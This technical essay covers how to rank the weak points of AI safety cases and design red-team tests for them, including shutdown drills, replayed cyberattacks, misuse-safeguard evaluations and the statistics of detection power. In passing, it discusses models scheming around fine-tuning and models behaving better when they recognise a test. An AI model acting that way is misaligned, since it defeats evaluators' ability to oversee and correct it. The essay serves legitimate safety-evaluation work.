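The two measures differ most where the developer is confident. Suppose the developer had put its confidence in the drill's side-claim at 0.98. Refuting a doubt about the claim could add at most 2% to the total, so the impact would be close to 0, but sustaining the doubt would still defeat the whole argument. A team that ranked by impact alone would test the developer's firmest beliefs last, although outsiders are there partly to find overconfidence. It is better to record the gain and the loss separately and choose targets by the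 loss.

Barrett and colleagues tried estimating the probabilities with an automated version of the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts gives estimates over several rounds, using language models as the experts. They ran it ten times on the doubts in the original cyber template. Most of the estimates fell between 62% and 73%, and each had a standard deviation of about 4 to 7 percentage points between runs. The one clear exception, at 19%, was the doubt that models might scheme to get around fine-tuning. The procedure is fairly repeatable, but most of its estimates are too close together to be much help in ranking the doubts.

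### When redundancy hides a shared assumption

In the seven-day argument, the arithmetic adds little because sorting the inputs from lowest to highest gives the same ranking. If a reviewer sets each input to 1 in turn, the product rises to 0.29 for the detection evidence (originally 0.6), to 0.25 for the drill's side-claim (originally 0.7), and to smaller values for the rest. Calculation becomes more useful when several branches support the same claim and any one of them might be enough.

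Suppose the developer, worried about D1, pays an outside security firm to watch for novel attacks alongside its own monitoring desk. Each channel has its own staff and tools, and the developer's confidence in each channel's staff and tools is 0.95. Both channels also depend on a novel attack leaving traces someone would recognise, and the developer's confidence in that is 0.9 (both numbers are invented).

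Each channel works with a probability of 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855, so the doubt about each is 0.145. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the doubts about diverse sources of support, assuming those doubts are independent. This gives a combined doubt of 0.145 × 0.145, or about 2.1%.

But the two channels share an assumption that has a 10% probability of being false. If it is false, both fail. If it is true, both fail only when each has a separate problem, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. The total doubt is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0025, or 10.2%, almost five times the first figure.

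The correct calculation also shows that the common assumption is the better target for red-teaming. Raising confidence in the staff and tools of both channels from 0.95 to 0.99 would reduce the doubt only from 10.2% to 10.0%. Raising confidence in the common assumption from 0.9 to 0.95 would reduce it to 5.2%. A red team that tested each channel separately, using attacks that left familiar traces, could report that both channels passed without reducing the doubt about the common assumption.

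Often nobody knows how much two branches share. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, recommends using bounds unless someone has demonstrated independence. The probability that two safeguards both fail can be as high as the smaller of their separate failure probabilities. For the two channels that is 14.5%, and a reviewer who can't rule out further shared assumptions should use that figure. Bloomfield and Rushby reach a similar result by adding independence to the argument as a side-claim. In their example, testing and code analysis together give 99.5% confidence in a claim about software. With only 90% confidence that the two are diverse and sufficient, confidence in the software claim drops to about 89.5%.

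When every branch is necessary, a shared assumption has the opposite effect and can make confidence look too low. If the estimates for revision and shutdown each include a separate doubt about commercial pressure, multiplying them counts that doubt twice. In both cases, a doubt about an assumption that several claims share should move up the list, because one investigation can settle it for all of them.

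### The objections to quantified confidence

Many engineers would stop before doing any of these calculations. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in the NASA report *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve techniques, most of them more elaborate than the two Assurance 2.0 rules. They changed the inputs or layout of the inventors' worked examples, looked for implausible results, and found some for nine of the twelve techniques. The other three had no worked example that Graydon and Holloway could reproduce or suitably vary.

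In one example, Graydon and Holloway consider an argument that a system is safe because its developers have dealt with 21 hazards. They changed the evidence for one hazard from good to very poor, from 0.80 to 0.05 on the technique's scale of sufficiency. The score for overall safety fell only from 0.801 to 0.765, because the good evidence about other hazards masked the bad. They then described 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, and the score dropped to 0.079. With another technique, cutting confidence that the hazard list was complete from 85% to 0.1% lowered confidence in safety only from 89% to 86%.

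Graydon and Holloway also point out that nobody has trustworthy data on how well a given kind of evidence supports a given kind of claim, so the inputs are expert guesses. A precise result may lead decision makers to trust those guesses more than they should. Repeatability doesn't establish accuracy either, since a technique that always answered "medium" would be perfectly repeatable. The same limitation applies to the automated Delphi panel. Graydon and Holloway conclude that nobody should rely on a technique to decide whether to put a critical system into service unless there is strong direct evidence that the technique is trustworthy.

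Bloomfield and Rushby accept part of this and no longer recommend the product or the sum of doubts for general use, because both give very low confidence in any large argument, largely regardless of how the argument works. They keep both as special-purpose indicators and choose a formula according to how the sub-claims support the parent claim. The choice greatly affects the result. In their example, three sub-claims with confidence of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8 give the parent claim a confidence of 0.55 by the sum of doubts, 0.612 by the product, 0.85 if they are treated as equally weighted, separate parts of the problem, and 0.997 if they are treated as independent ways of removing the same doubts.

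Bloomfield and Rushby reply to the counterexamples that in Assurance 2.0 the logic is checked first, so an argument with one very weak hazard claim would fail before anyone calculated its confidence. This is a fair answer for a finished safety case, but a red team works on an unfinished one. Under the same framework, confidence in a claim is meaningless while a doubt about it remains unresolved, and the red team is there because doubts remain. Bloomfield and Rushby also support their reply with analysis, not with the controlled experiments or historical studies that Graydon and Holloway asked for.

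A better defence for this purpose is that the numbers are for comparison. Barrett and colleagues chose Assurance 2.0 partly because comparative judgements would be useful even if nobody could measure absolute confidence. For incomplete arguments, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) suggest deliberately exaggerated values, such as 95% for high confidence, 5% for low, and 1% for a side-claim that only marks a gap. The team assessing the argument then changes one value at a time to see which matters most. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) does this with one assumption, setting belief in it to full, partial and none and comparing the effects on the top claim.

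This defence is good enough for choosing targets, where a wrong number wastes some testing but doesn't by itself lead to the release of a dangerous system. Comparisons can still be wrong, as the misplaced figure for D2 shows. A team should trust an order that stays the same under reasonable changes to the inputs and formula, and treat doubts as tied if their order keeps changing.

The extra effort may still put teams off. Diemert and Weber (2026) note in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* that earlier research identified this effort as a barrier to adoption, and they propose a way to estimate it as arguments grow.

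### Ranking without numbers

Teams that accept the objections need another way to order their list. Counting resolved doubts, as in the "four out of six" for the medical keypad, can't show which of the remaining doubts matters most because, as *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) points out, the method doesn't define how much confidence each resolved doubt adds.

A workable alternative is to rank doubts by reach, then likelihood, then effort. A doubt's reach is the set of claims that would lose their support if the doubt proved right, so a doubt that defeats several branches ranks above one that defeats a single branch. Among doubts with similar reach, the team puts the likelier one first and writes down why. Effort only breaks ties, so an easy check doesn't come before a more important one. This procedure combines elements of the published methods and, like the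 score, has not been tested.

Here is how a team might apply it to the seven-day argument, with ratings that are again only illustrative:

| Order | Doubt | What fails if it is right | Likelihood | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attackers keep the malicious code, so taking the system offline doesn't end the attack. | Losses can continue after seven days, so meeting every deadline no longer limits the harm. | High | Low |
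| 2 | **D1:** Novel attacks go unnoticed for weeks. | The seven-day claim and the $1 billion limit | High | Medium |
| 3 | **D2:** Decision makers under pressure delay the shutdown. | The seven-day claim, possibly at both the revision and shutdown stages | Medium | High |
| 4 | The case waits in an inbox between stages. | The seven-day claim | Medium | Low |

Barrett and colleagues' method gives the top-ranked doubt no score, because the argument contains no claim that shutting down ends the attack. A ranking in words can include an assumption as soon as someone thinks of it. Analysts could probably settle this doubt by asking what attackers would already have saved, which would leave D1 as the red team's first target.

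Ratings in words can also be misunderstood. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that planners of the Bay of Pigs invasion understood "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. Before the Challenger disaster, though, managers relied on numerical risk estimates over engineers' concerns about seals in cold weather. A team using words should agree in advance on what each word means. "High" might mean that the reviewers would be surprised if the doubt proved wrong, and "low" that they would believe it only after seeing an unusual chain of events.

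The team also has to decide what to do with doubts too small to test. Bloomfield and Rushby classify leftover doubts by the risk they pose. Significant doubts are above the threshold for concern, and the developer must remove or reduce them. Minor doubts are acceptable individually but could exceed the threshold together, so someone has to count them. A team might tolerate ten unresolved warnings from a code-checking tool, for example, but not a hundred. Negligible doubts stay below the threshold even in large numbers. A red team can look for a cause that many minor doubts share, such as one overworked reviewer who dismissed all the warnings, and test that instead.

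## Turning a weak point into a test of the system

A ranked doubt such as D1 only describes what might be wrong. Before a red team can test it, someone has to decide what the testers will do to the developer's organisation, what they will measure, and which results would count against the claim. The reviewers first remove the doubts that no attack could settle.

### Sorting the doubts by what could settle them

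A doubt should go to the red team if testers could stage a situation in which the claim would visibly fail. Reviewers can settle many other doubts by reading, calculating, or asking the developer what a word means. A few can be settled only after the system has been in use for months. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides the evidence in AI safety cases into seven overlapping families, including empirical results, expert judgement, formal methods and data from operation. For each doubt, a reviewer can ask which family of evidence would settle it.

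| Doubt | What could settle it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **D1:** Novel attacks go unnoticed for weeks. | Records, then a test | Dates of past attacks answer part of it, and the developer's own monitoring has to answer the rest. |
| **D2:** Decision makers under pressure delay the shutdown. | A test | People can't reliably predict what they would do when facing a large loss. |
| The case waits in an inbox between stages. | A test of several stages together | The delay appears only when one team hands over to another. |
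| Nobody has defined what makes an attack "novel". | Analysis | The developer has to choose a definition. |
| The evidence for the $1 billion limit leaves out losses before detection. | Analysis | The inference is invalid whatever the system does. |
| The argument counts only financial harm. | Analysis | This is a decision about what the safety case should cover. |
| Victims may keep serious attacks secret. | Literature and expert judgement | The missing incidents happened at other organisations. |
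| New forms of attack may outpace the monitoring. | Operation over time | Testers can't replay attacks that nobody has invented. |

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* mentions the doubt about financial harm as one reviewers could add. The last two come from the original template by Goemans and colleagues.

Analysis sometimes has to come before a higher-ranked test. Testers can't choose incidents for D1 until the developer has defined "novel", because the developer could otherwise dismiss any missed attack as ordinary. For a doubt that only time can settle, the reviewers should write down what the developer will record after release and when someone will check those records, or the doubt may drop off the list.

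### Six decisions to make before testing

The team starts by negating the claim. The detection claim covers *all* novel cyberattacks, so a single attack that goes undetected for more than a day makes it false. The shutdown claim is harder to negate because its one-day clock could start before anyone has detected the attack. It is sensible to start the clock when the staff who revise the safety case report that the top-level claim no longer holds. The developer should reword the claim to say this before the test.

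Next, the team names the observation that would show the claim is false. Both deadlines need a start time, an end time and someone to record them. In a real emergency, people often have to reconstruct the start time afterwards, but testers who stage the emergency know it exactly.

The third decision is where the system ends. Weissman (1995), in *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems*, includes hardware, software, facilities, procedures and human actions in the protected system. To find the parts that matter, Weissman describes drawing a timeline of routine security operations, adding what users and administrators do, and then adding failures and overloads at the worst possible moments. A timeline for the seven-day argument would include the night shift on the monitoring desk and the weekend when the executive on call is on a plane.

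The team then states what the adversary knows and can do. The claim should determine whether the testers imitate an insider or an outsider, since the two require different tests. D2 involves no attacker, so for that test the team has to specify how much commercial pressure the decision makers will face and who will apply it.

The fifth decision is the budget and the stopping rule. Weissman lists five ways for a penetration test (an authorised attack on a computer system to find its weaknesses) to end. The testers may find a set number of flaws, use up a set amount of time, reach a dummy target, violate the security policy sufficiently, or, most often, run out of money. A test aimed at one defeater can use a more informative rule, stopping once it has produced enough observations to settle the defeater under criteria everyone accepted in advance.

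Finally, the team and the developer agree in writing what each outcome would mean before anyone sees a result. After a failure, a developer will be tempted to call the conditions untypical, and testers may want to count any oddity as a success. The agreement should treat a pass as limited evidence. Geer and Harthorne, in *Penetration Testing*, argue that penetration testing can at most prove insecurity, by falsifying the hypothesis that a system is secure. The agreement also needs a category for void tests, such as a surprise drill that someone leaked.

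A completed plan for the two doubts could look like this. The numbers are illustrative.

| | D1: slow detection | D2: pressure on decision makers |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Incident monitoring detects all novel cyberattacks within 1 day. | The developer takes the system offline within 1 day of a report that the top-level claim is false. |
| Negation | At least one novel attack goes undetected for longer. | The system is still online a day after the report. |
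| Test | Replay past novel incidents without telling the monitoring staff. | Run an unannounced shutdown drill with a realistic commercial cost. |
| Observation | Hours from the attackers' first action to the first log entry that treats it as a possible new attack | Hours from the report to the order for a full shutdown, and from the order to the loss of access in one sales region |
| System boundary | Information feeds, detection tools, analysts on every shift, and the incident log | Executives and their deputies, the emergency protocol, the engineers who carry out the order, and the sales and legal staff who may object |
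| Adversary | Attackers with the skills and secrecy they had in the original incident | No attacker; a sales director and a large customer argue for delay |
| Budget and stopping rule | Twelve incidents over eight weeks; each replay ends after 48 hours | One drill within three months; it ends at shutdown or after 24 hours, with at most four hours' outage in the region |
| Result that sustains the doubt | Any incident takes more than a day to detect. | The order or the regional shutdown comes late, or executives exempt some customers. |
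| Result that refutes it | The staff detect all twelve in time; this covers only attacks like these. | Both come in time; this covers only these people and this level of cost. |
| Void | The feed fails, or staff learn which incidents are replays. | A decision maker learns that it is a drill. |

### Replaying old attacks for D1

The testers can do part of this work without staging an attack. For each past incident, they look up when the attackers first acted and when the first trace appeared in a source the developer watches. If the gap is longer than a day, the developer could not have detected the attack in time from those sources.

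Many incidents may fail at this point. Barrett and colleagues suggest the monitoring could combine automated analysis of dark-web chat groups with intelligence feeds shared by companies' security centres. Both sources can reveal an attack only after someone has noticed or discussed it. They help most when each reveals attacks the other misses, which the testers can check from the same dates.

The developer could reasonably reply that it has a source of information the earlier victims lacked, because an AI-enabled attack might leave traces in the developer's usage logs. The live replay tests this possibility. For each incident, the testers write usage records for the part the AI system might have played, and release them with the outside reports at the original intervals.

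These records are guesses, so testers could make the attack too easy or too hard to spot. To address this, testers can write a conspicuous version and a discreet version, and use each for half of the incidents. If the staff miss a conspicuous attack, the developer has little reason to call the test unfair. If they catch only the conspicuous ones, D1 is still a serious doubt.

Hindsight can also make the replay too easy to detect, because analysts may recognise a famous incident and their tools may contain detection rules written because of it. The testers should disguise names and other incidental details, and run the replay through a copy of the tools with the rules that existed before the incident. They can then mix any alerts into the real monitoring desk's ordinary alerts for the day, because a dedicated test desk would watch more closely than a tired analyst with a full queue.

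As a control, the testers should send a few familiar attacks through the same feed. If the staff miss those too, the testers should check their own equipment before blaming the staff.

### A shutdown drill that costs something for D2

A company that would stall in an emergency could have passed the earlier drill, so the new drill has to give the company a reason to stall. Decision makers should receive a credible report that the safety case has failed, at a time when shutting down would be expensive, such as the week of a product launch. They must believe their order will take the whole system offline.

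A full outage would harm customers who never agreed to the test. A small control group can avoid most of that harm by intercepting the order and letting it through in only one region, for a few hours, after excluding customers such as hospitals. The executives still make their decision expecting the full loss, and the engineers still have to cut off real users. The board or its chair has to approve the deception beforehand.

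The people arguing for delay should use only arguments that would come up in reality. A customer can threaten to leave, and the sales director can ask for a second opinion. They should not forge instructions or block the engineers, because D2 concerns pressure rather than sabotage.

The developer can't repeat this drill freely, because executives who have been through one may assume that the next alarm is also a drill. That would spoil later tests and could slow the response to a real attack. The team therefore gets one good observation, and should not run the drill until the feeds, recording arrangements and control group are ready.

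### Where security testing already does this

Much of this procedure resembles the flaw hypothesis methodology, a 1970s method that the American software company System Development Corporation developed while attacking its clients' computer systems. *Michigan terminal system*, an account of students attacking a university operating system, refers readers to Richard Linde and Clark Weissman for the full description.

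Weissman's later handbook applies the method to systems that process secret information for the US government. Developers seeking one of the higher security ratings had to supply a chain of evidence showing that the system's operation, hardware, code and specifications all conformed to a security policy. Weissman treats a penetration test as a search for flaws and defines a flaw as a counter-argument to this evidence, so a confirmed flaw is very close to a sustained defeater.

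The work has four stages:

1. The testers study the evidence and write down suspected flaws, one to a sheet.
2. They rank the sheets by likelihood, damage and effort, then try to confirm or reject them.
3. They ask whether each confirmed flaw is an instance of a more general weakness.
4. They recommend repairs, or outside controls for flaws that the developer can't repair.

In the second stage, testers settle most suspicions by reading code and documents. They keep live tests mainly for flaws that are complex or depend on timing, because such tests take a lot of work to design and run. Weissman estimates that four people working for six months on a weakly protected system would write about 1,000 sheets, assess the 400 with the highest priority, and confirm 50 to 100 flaws. This means that 75% to 88% of the assessed suspicions would not be confirmed, so if a team tests only D1 and D2, one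 of them may well be wrong.

The third stage is worth copying, and none of the six decisions above covers it. When Linde's team tested an IBM operating system, it traced a simple coding error to a macro, a reusable piece of code that had spread the same mistake to several places. Similarly, if the drill shows that executives delay a shutdown, the reviewers should look for every other claim that relies on employees acting against the company's commercial interest.

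In this method, testers use the developer's evidence to understand the system and choose many of their targets. Weissman's ten most productive sources of suspicions include unclear designs, unmet assumptions and gaps between documented policy and actual practice. But experience with flaws in similar systems is first on the list, and testers can't get that from reading the argument. Testers also look for combinations of minor flaws that are serious together.

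The method emphasizes record-keeping. The Michigan students kept a written report of every suspected flaw, whether or not they confirmed it. According to UC Davis' *ECS 235A, Computer and Information Security* (2025), a course that still teaches the method, the value of a penetration study comes from its documentation and conclusions rather than from whether the attackers got in.

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, also link claims to attacks. The developer writes a "security target" that lists the threats, the product's security functions and the assumptions about where people will use it. Evaluators search public sources for known vulnerabilities and, except at the lowest level of analysis, study the design documents for new ones. They try to exploit what they find. They rate each attack by the time, expertise, knowledge of the product,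 access and equipment it needs, and judge whether the product resists attackers up to a stated strength.

Common Criteria evaluators take the claims and the design from the developer and add a scale for attacker strength. A team testing D1 could use a similar scale to rate how well the replayed attacks were hidden. The Common Criteria are a poor model for D2, however, because evaluators accept assumptions about the operating environment without testing them. A security target could easily include the assumption that staff follow the shutdown protocol.

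### The closest practice in AI

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a five-step process for evaluating safeguards, the measures meant to stop people misusing a model. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve, lists the safeguards, collects evidence that they are sufficient, plans regular reassessment, and decides whether the evidence and the plan justify the claim. A companion template turns the principles into questions for the developer to answer.

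Stating the requirements is the most important step for argument-directed testing. A usage policy might forbid people to use the model for cyberattacks, but a prohibition doesn't specify what the system will do. The Institute recommends rewriting it as a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use, and adding the threat actors and assumptions. A reviewer can negate a requirement in this form. But the process doesn't include identifying the weakest part of the final justification, so testers learn what to evaluate but not where to concentrate.

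*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) goes further and connects red-team results to a decision. Its hypothetical developer has an AI assistant that, without safeguards, could help novices (people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000) cause large-scale harm. The developer must argue that the safeguards keep expected harm below a threshold.

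A red team tries to get the assistant to fulfil a fixed set of harmful requests. The developer records how long each member spends evading the safeguards and grades the answers from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant without safeguards). It then combines the results to estimate the time needed to get any given number of requests fulfilled. This estimate is one input to what the paper calls an uplift model.

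| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Number of attempts to cause the harm, damage per success, and how long people are willing to keep trying | Experts on the threat |
| Chance of success after a given time without the assistant | Experts on the threat |
| Chance of success after a given time with an unprotected assistant, and requests made per day | Experts, using tests of the model's capabilities |
| Time needed to evade the safeguards | Red team |

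For each scenario, the expected harm is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts, *D* the damage per success, *p*(*t*) the chance of success after spending time *t*, and *f*(*t*) the distribution of time that people spend. The output is the difference in annual expected harm between releasing the protected assistant and releasing no assistant.

The model represents the safeguards as a delay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice needs 200 answers and would make 10 requests a day, so the work takes 20 days without safeguards. If the red team's results imply that evading the safeguards adds 30 days, the novice reaches the same chance of success on day 50. The safeguards reduce the risk to the extent that people give up before then.

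The calculation rests on six assumptions:

- Only people who spend at least two weeks on an attempt can succeed.
- The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time.
- Attempts are independent of each other.
- The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes.
- Novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards.
- They aim for a fixed number of answers per day and gain little from more.

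Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of these assumptions are false, but think the developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. They also describe the model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters. Even so, it connects the red team's result to the argument's risk estimate. If a tester halves the evasion time, anyone can calculate how much the estimated risk changes, which a count of successful attacks alone would not allow.

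The case also addresses doubts that can't be settled until the system is in use. Safeguards may weaken after release because many more people look for ways around them, so the red team keeps working and the developer promises to correct any dangerous trend within one month. In one simulation, all the safeguards suddenly failed, and the risk took three months to cross the threshold. On those figures, one month is fast enough if the developer keeps its promise.

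That proviso looks like the weakest point in the case. The evidence that the developer will respond within a month is its own policy of doing so. The red team measures the safeguards at length, but nobody tests the response. Practising it in drills before release, as recommended in a footnote, would help, although a drill that cost the developer nothing would be open to the same objection as D2. A team that chose its targets from the argument would probably test the response early.

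### How a test can miss its claim

Testers often have to use a substitute for the real system, and the two may differ in ways that matter. In the misuse case, the developer updates the safeguards after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours during the evaluation, but only every 24 hours after release. The testers may therefore face safeguards that adapt faster than the real ones. This counts as conservative in the case because experts judge that novices gain nothing from more than three answers a day. If that judgement is wrong, the evaluation overstates how long evasion takes. A team that uses a substitute should record each difference from the real system and which way it could bias the result.

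A team can also draw a conclusion about the whole system from testing one component. Clymer and colleagues test account bans separately, because testers who kept getting banned would spend less time looking for other weaknesses. Instead of banning testers, they tell them when they would have lost an account and add a time penalty, which a second red team helps to estimate. The separate results can then be recombined.

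The plans for D1 and D2 have no such link. A developer could pass both tests and still take three weeks to go offline, because neither covers the revision of the safety case or the handovers between teams. To test the seven-day claim, the testers could let one of the twelve replays continue after the staff detect it. The safety case would then go through revision and on to the executives, and the shutdown drill would begin when it reached them. This combined test takes longer and can go wrong in more ways, so it makes sense only after the separate tests have worked.

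Red teams also drift towards whatever is easy to attack. Weissman recalls a test in the early 1980s in which a security-conscious agency challenged a team to reach a dummy file. The team took control of the operating system within an hour, and the agency, convinced, stopped the exercise. Weissman took this as a warning against such treasure hunts, because testers spend their effort preparing a break-in instead of looking for more flaws.

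In the running example, testers may be tempted to concentrate on the model's refusals, because they can attack those from a desk and have results the same day, while the shutdown drill needs the board's consent and months of preparation. To guard against this, the team can report how many hours it spent on each ranked doubt. If the board refuses the drill, the report should list D2 as untested, and the shutdown claim should remain unsupported until someone finds another way to settle it.

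## Interpreting a break and a failure to break

Suppose the team runs the twelve replays planned for D1, and the monitoring staff detect every attack within a day. How strongly this supports the detection claim depends on how likely the testers were to expose slow detection if it existed.

### What a clean result adds

Detection power, written *d*, is the probability that a red team finds a flaw of the kind it is looking for, if the flaw exists. Let *p* be the confidence in the claim before the test, and assume for now that a true claim never produces a break. A clean result can then come about in two ways. The claim may be true, which has probability *p*, or it may be false and the testers missed the flaw, which has probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). The new confidence is the first probability as a share of the total:

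*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*))

In the running example, confidence that the developer detects attacks in time is 0.6, given the evidence. Of 100 developers in that position, 60 would detect attacks in time. A red team with a detection power of 0.9 would expose 36 of the other 40 and miss 4. That leaves 64 clean results, 60 of them from developers who detect attacks in time, so a clean result raises confidence to 60/64, or about 0.94.

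| Detection power | Confidence in detection after a clean result | Confidence in the seven-day claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.29 |

Each part would need to reach 99.3% for 95% confidence overall, which takes a detection power of about 0.99. Even that achieves little on its own, as the last column shows. The column applies the product rule with the other six inputs unchanged, and the doubts about revision, shutdown and delays between stages remain.

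The column also leaves the side-claim about the detection evidence at 0.8. If the replays test the detection claim as a whole, its starting probability is 0.48. A clean result at a detection power of 0.9 then gives 0.90 for the detection claim and 0.33 for the seven-day claim, which is better but still poor.

A clean result from a test of the whole seven-day process, with the same detection power of 0.9, would raise confidence in the seven-day claim from 0.17 to 0.68. Even with a detection power of 0.5, it would raise confidence to 0.30, slightly more than the 0.27 from testing detection alone with a power of 0.9. This is a good reason to attempt the combined exercise, although a long exercise involving many people may well have low detection power.

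### Estimating detection power

The most direct method is to plant flaws and count how many the testers find. In the running example's copy of the monitoring system used for the replays, someone outside the red team could secretly switch off an information feed during the night shift and see whether the testers report the resulting delay.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) planted defects to test a set of automated checks meant to stop false claims from getting a passing verdict. Its reported results for six types of attack add up to 47 of 61 defects stopped, or 77%. But 39 of the defects were of a single type, and the checks stopped all of those. They stopped only 8 of the other 22, and none of the seven tests written to test nothing. An average over planted defects therefore depends heavily on which defects were chosen. After repairs, the checks stopped all the defects that had got through,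 but success on defects that guided the repairs is weak evidence about new ones.

Planted flaws also tend to be the kind people already know how to look for. Paul and Holmes (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Kill Scores*, estimated that 17.5% of the behaviours expected of the software they studied had no test. More than half of these gaps were in code whose tests caught most planted faults.

Planting only a few flaws also leaves the estimate of detection power uncertain. If testers find nine of ten planted flaws, the natural estimate is 0.9, but the one-sided 95% lower limit is about 0.61. If that limit is used, a clean result raises confidence in detection to 0.79 instead of 0.94. To show with 95% confidence that detection power is at least 0.99, the testers would have to find 299 planted flaws in a row.

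A second method is to run the test on the monitoring system as it stood before a real attack slipped through, and check whether the test exposes the weakness. These flaws are at least real, but they include only those that somebody eventually noticed, which were probably easier to find than the ones still hidden. Testers who remember the incident also know where to look.

The team can also estimate detection power by comparing the flaws found by two groups of testers working independently. If group B finds 10 flaws and group A finds 6 of the same ones, that suggests a detection power of 0.6 for A. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by counting how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. The estimate is too high if both groups use the same tools and so find the same easy flaws, and too low if they specialise in different kinds of flaw. If neither group finds anything,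 the method gives no estimate.

Whichever method the team uses, the figure applies only to the campaign that produced it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the makeup of the red team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can all change the results considerably. A figure from a two-month campaign by specialists doesn't apply to a two-day exercise by generalists.

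All three estimates overstate detection power when a model behaves better under test than in use. Suppose testers find a planted dangerous behaviour 90% of the time in a reference model that doesn't try to hide it. If the real model would recognise half the tests and behave well in those, detection power is about 0.45. A clean result then raises confidence from 0.6 to only 0.73. People can also behave differently under test. Executives who suspect a drill, for example, may order a shutdown more promptly than they would in an emergency.

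### Deciding what a break has broken

A break needs checking too. *GreyZone* (2026), a study of attacks on applications built around AI agents, describes an automated red-teaming service that used an application's replies to improve its request for a secret credential. The attack made progress but never obtained the credential. *GreyZone* recommends checking outcomes against explicit success criteria and recording how each outcome came about. In the shutdown drill, an executive who asks for a second opinion breaks the shutdown claim only if the deadline passes.

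Once the team has confirmed a break, it has to work out where in the argument the break belongs.

**A break may falsify the targeted claim.** If staff take 30 hours to notice one of the replayed attacks, D1 is sustained. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett et al.) distinguishes between an exploratory defeater, which leaves a claim unsupported if it is sustained, and an exact one, which makes the claim false. Before the test, D1 was only a reason to doubt the evidence, but the late detection shows that the claim itself is false. The seven-day claim above it is now unsupported but not necessarily false, because the staff who revise the safety case might finish early and make up the lost hours.

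**It may damage a different claim.** Suppose staff detect an attack in five hours, but their report doesn't reach the people responsible for the safety case until after the weekend. The detection claim has passed, but the reviewers should record a new defeater against the side-claim that there is no delay between stages. Since nobody agreed in advance what would count as a failure of this side-claim, the developer may fairly ask for a second test with agreed criteria, but the side-claim is unsupported until then.

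**The break may not affect any claim in the argument.** Suppose the shutdown drill cuts off customers' security teams who were using the AI system for defense. The argument includes deadlines for going offline but no claim about the harm this could cause. To decide whether this is a gap, reviewers can ask whether the top claim could be false while every other written claim stayed true. Here it could, because a shutdown during an attack might make the losses worse, so the argument needs another claim. A jailbreak reveals no such gap in the branch on conventional attacks, because that branch already assumes there are no safeguards.

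In each case the developer will want to repair the flaw and rerun the test. Passing the rerun shows that the repair worked on that attack, but restoring the claim about all novel attacks requires fresh incidents that the repair team hasn't seen.

### One counterexample or a sample

A single late detection disproves the claim about *all* novel attacks, but no number of timely detections can prove it. Detection power also depends on how often the claim fails. If the developer would miss one novel attack in five, twelve independent replays have a 93% chance of exposing at least one miss. The chance falls to 46% if the developer would miss one in twenty, and to 11% if it would miss one in a hundred. A team that reports a single figure for detection power should therefore state the failure rate it assumes.

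A developer who has seen one late detection may want to weaken the claim to "detects at least 95% of novel attacks within 1 day". One miss in twelve attacks is little evidence for or against this weaker claim, because a developer who detects exactly 95% in time would miss at least one of twelve 46% of the time. The same developer would miss three or more only 2% of the time, so three misses would be strong evidence against the claim. Twelve successes wouldn't establish the claim, because they are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a miss rate as high as 22%. The developer would need 59 successes in a row to lower that limit to 5%.

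Weakening the claim also affects the rest of the argument. The $1 billion limit is supposed to hold for any novel attack, but under the new wording some attacks will go unnoticed for longer than a day. The developer would have to show that those attacks do little damage or that something else stops them.

Some claims are comparisons, such as the claim that the model would not make attackers more capable. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends choosing the smallest effect that would matter for safety and recruiting enough participants for at least a 95% chance of detecting it. If a study finds no significant difference, the paper also recommends testing whether the effect lies within limits set in advance. A small study can easily miss a large difference.

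### When clean results can establish a low harm rate

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, July 2026) works out how much a clean result can show about rates of harm. It compares two hypotheses, an unacceptable rate of harmful outputs and an acceptable rate, usually half as high, and calculates how far a clean result on *n* independent prompts shifts the odds between them. Kaur calls the largest shift possible within a given testing budget the evidential ceiling.

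Clean results become less informative as harm becomes rarer. If the unacceptable rate is 1%, 458 clean prompts shift the odds towards safety by a factor of ten. At 0.1% it takes 4,602 prompts, and at 0.001% it takes 460,514, well above the 100,000 that Kaur treats as feasible. In Kaur's simulation of eight existing test suites, the chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% ranged from 15% to 59%. The harm rates are assumed, so these figures reflect the size of the suites, not their quality.

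Surprisingly, Kaur shows that finding no failures can be stronger evidence than finding a single failure. With 520 prompts and an unacceptable failure rate of 1%, finding none is 1.4 times as strong. Both results favour safety at that rate, because an unsafe model would be expected to fail about five times. A single failure both points towards danger and is weaker evidence than no failures only when the unacceptable rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. None of this helps a developer who has made a universal claim, because one confirmed failure defeats the claim.

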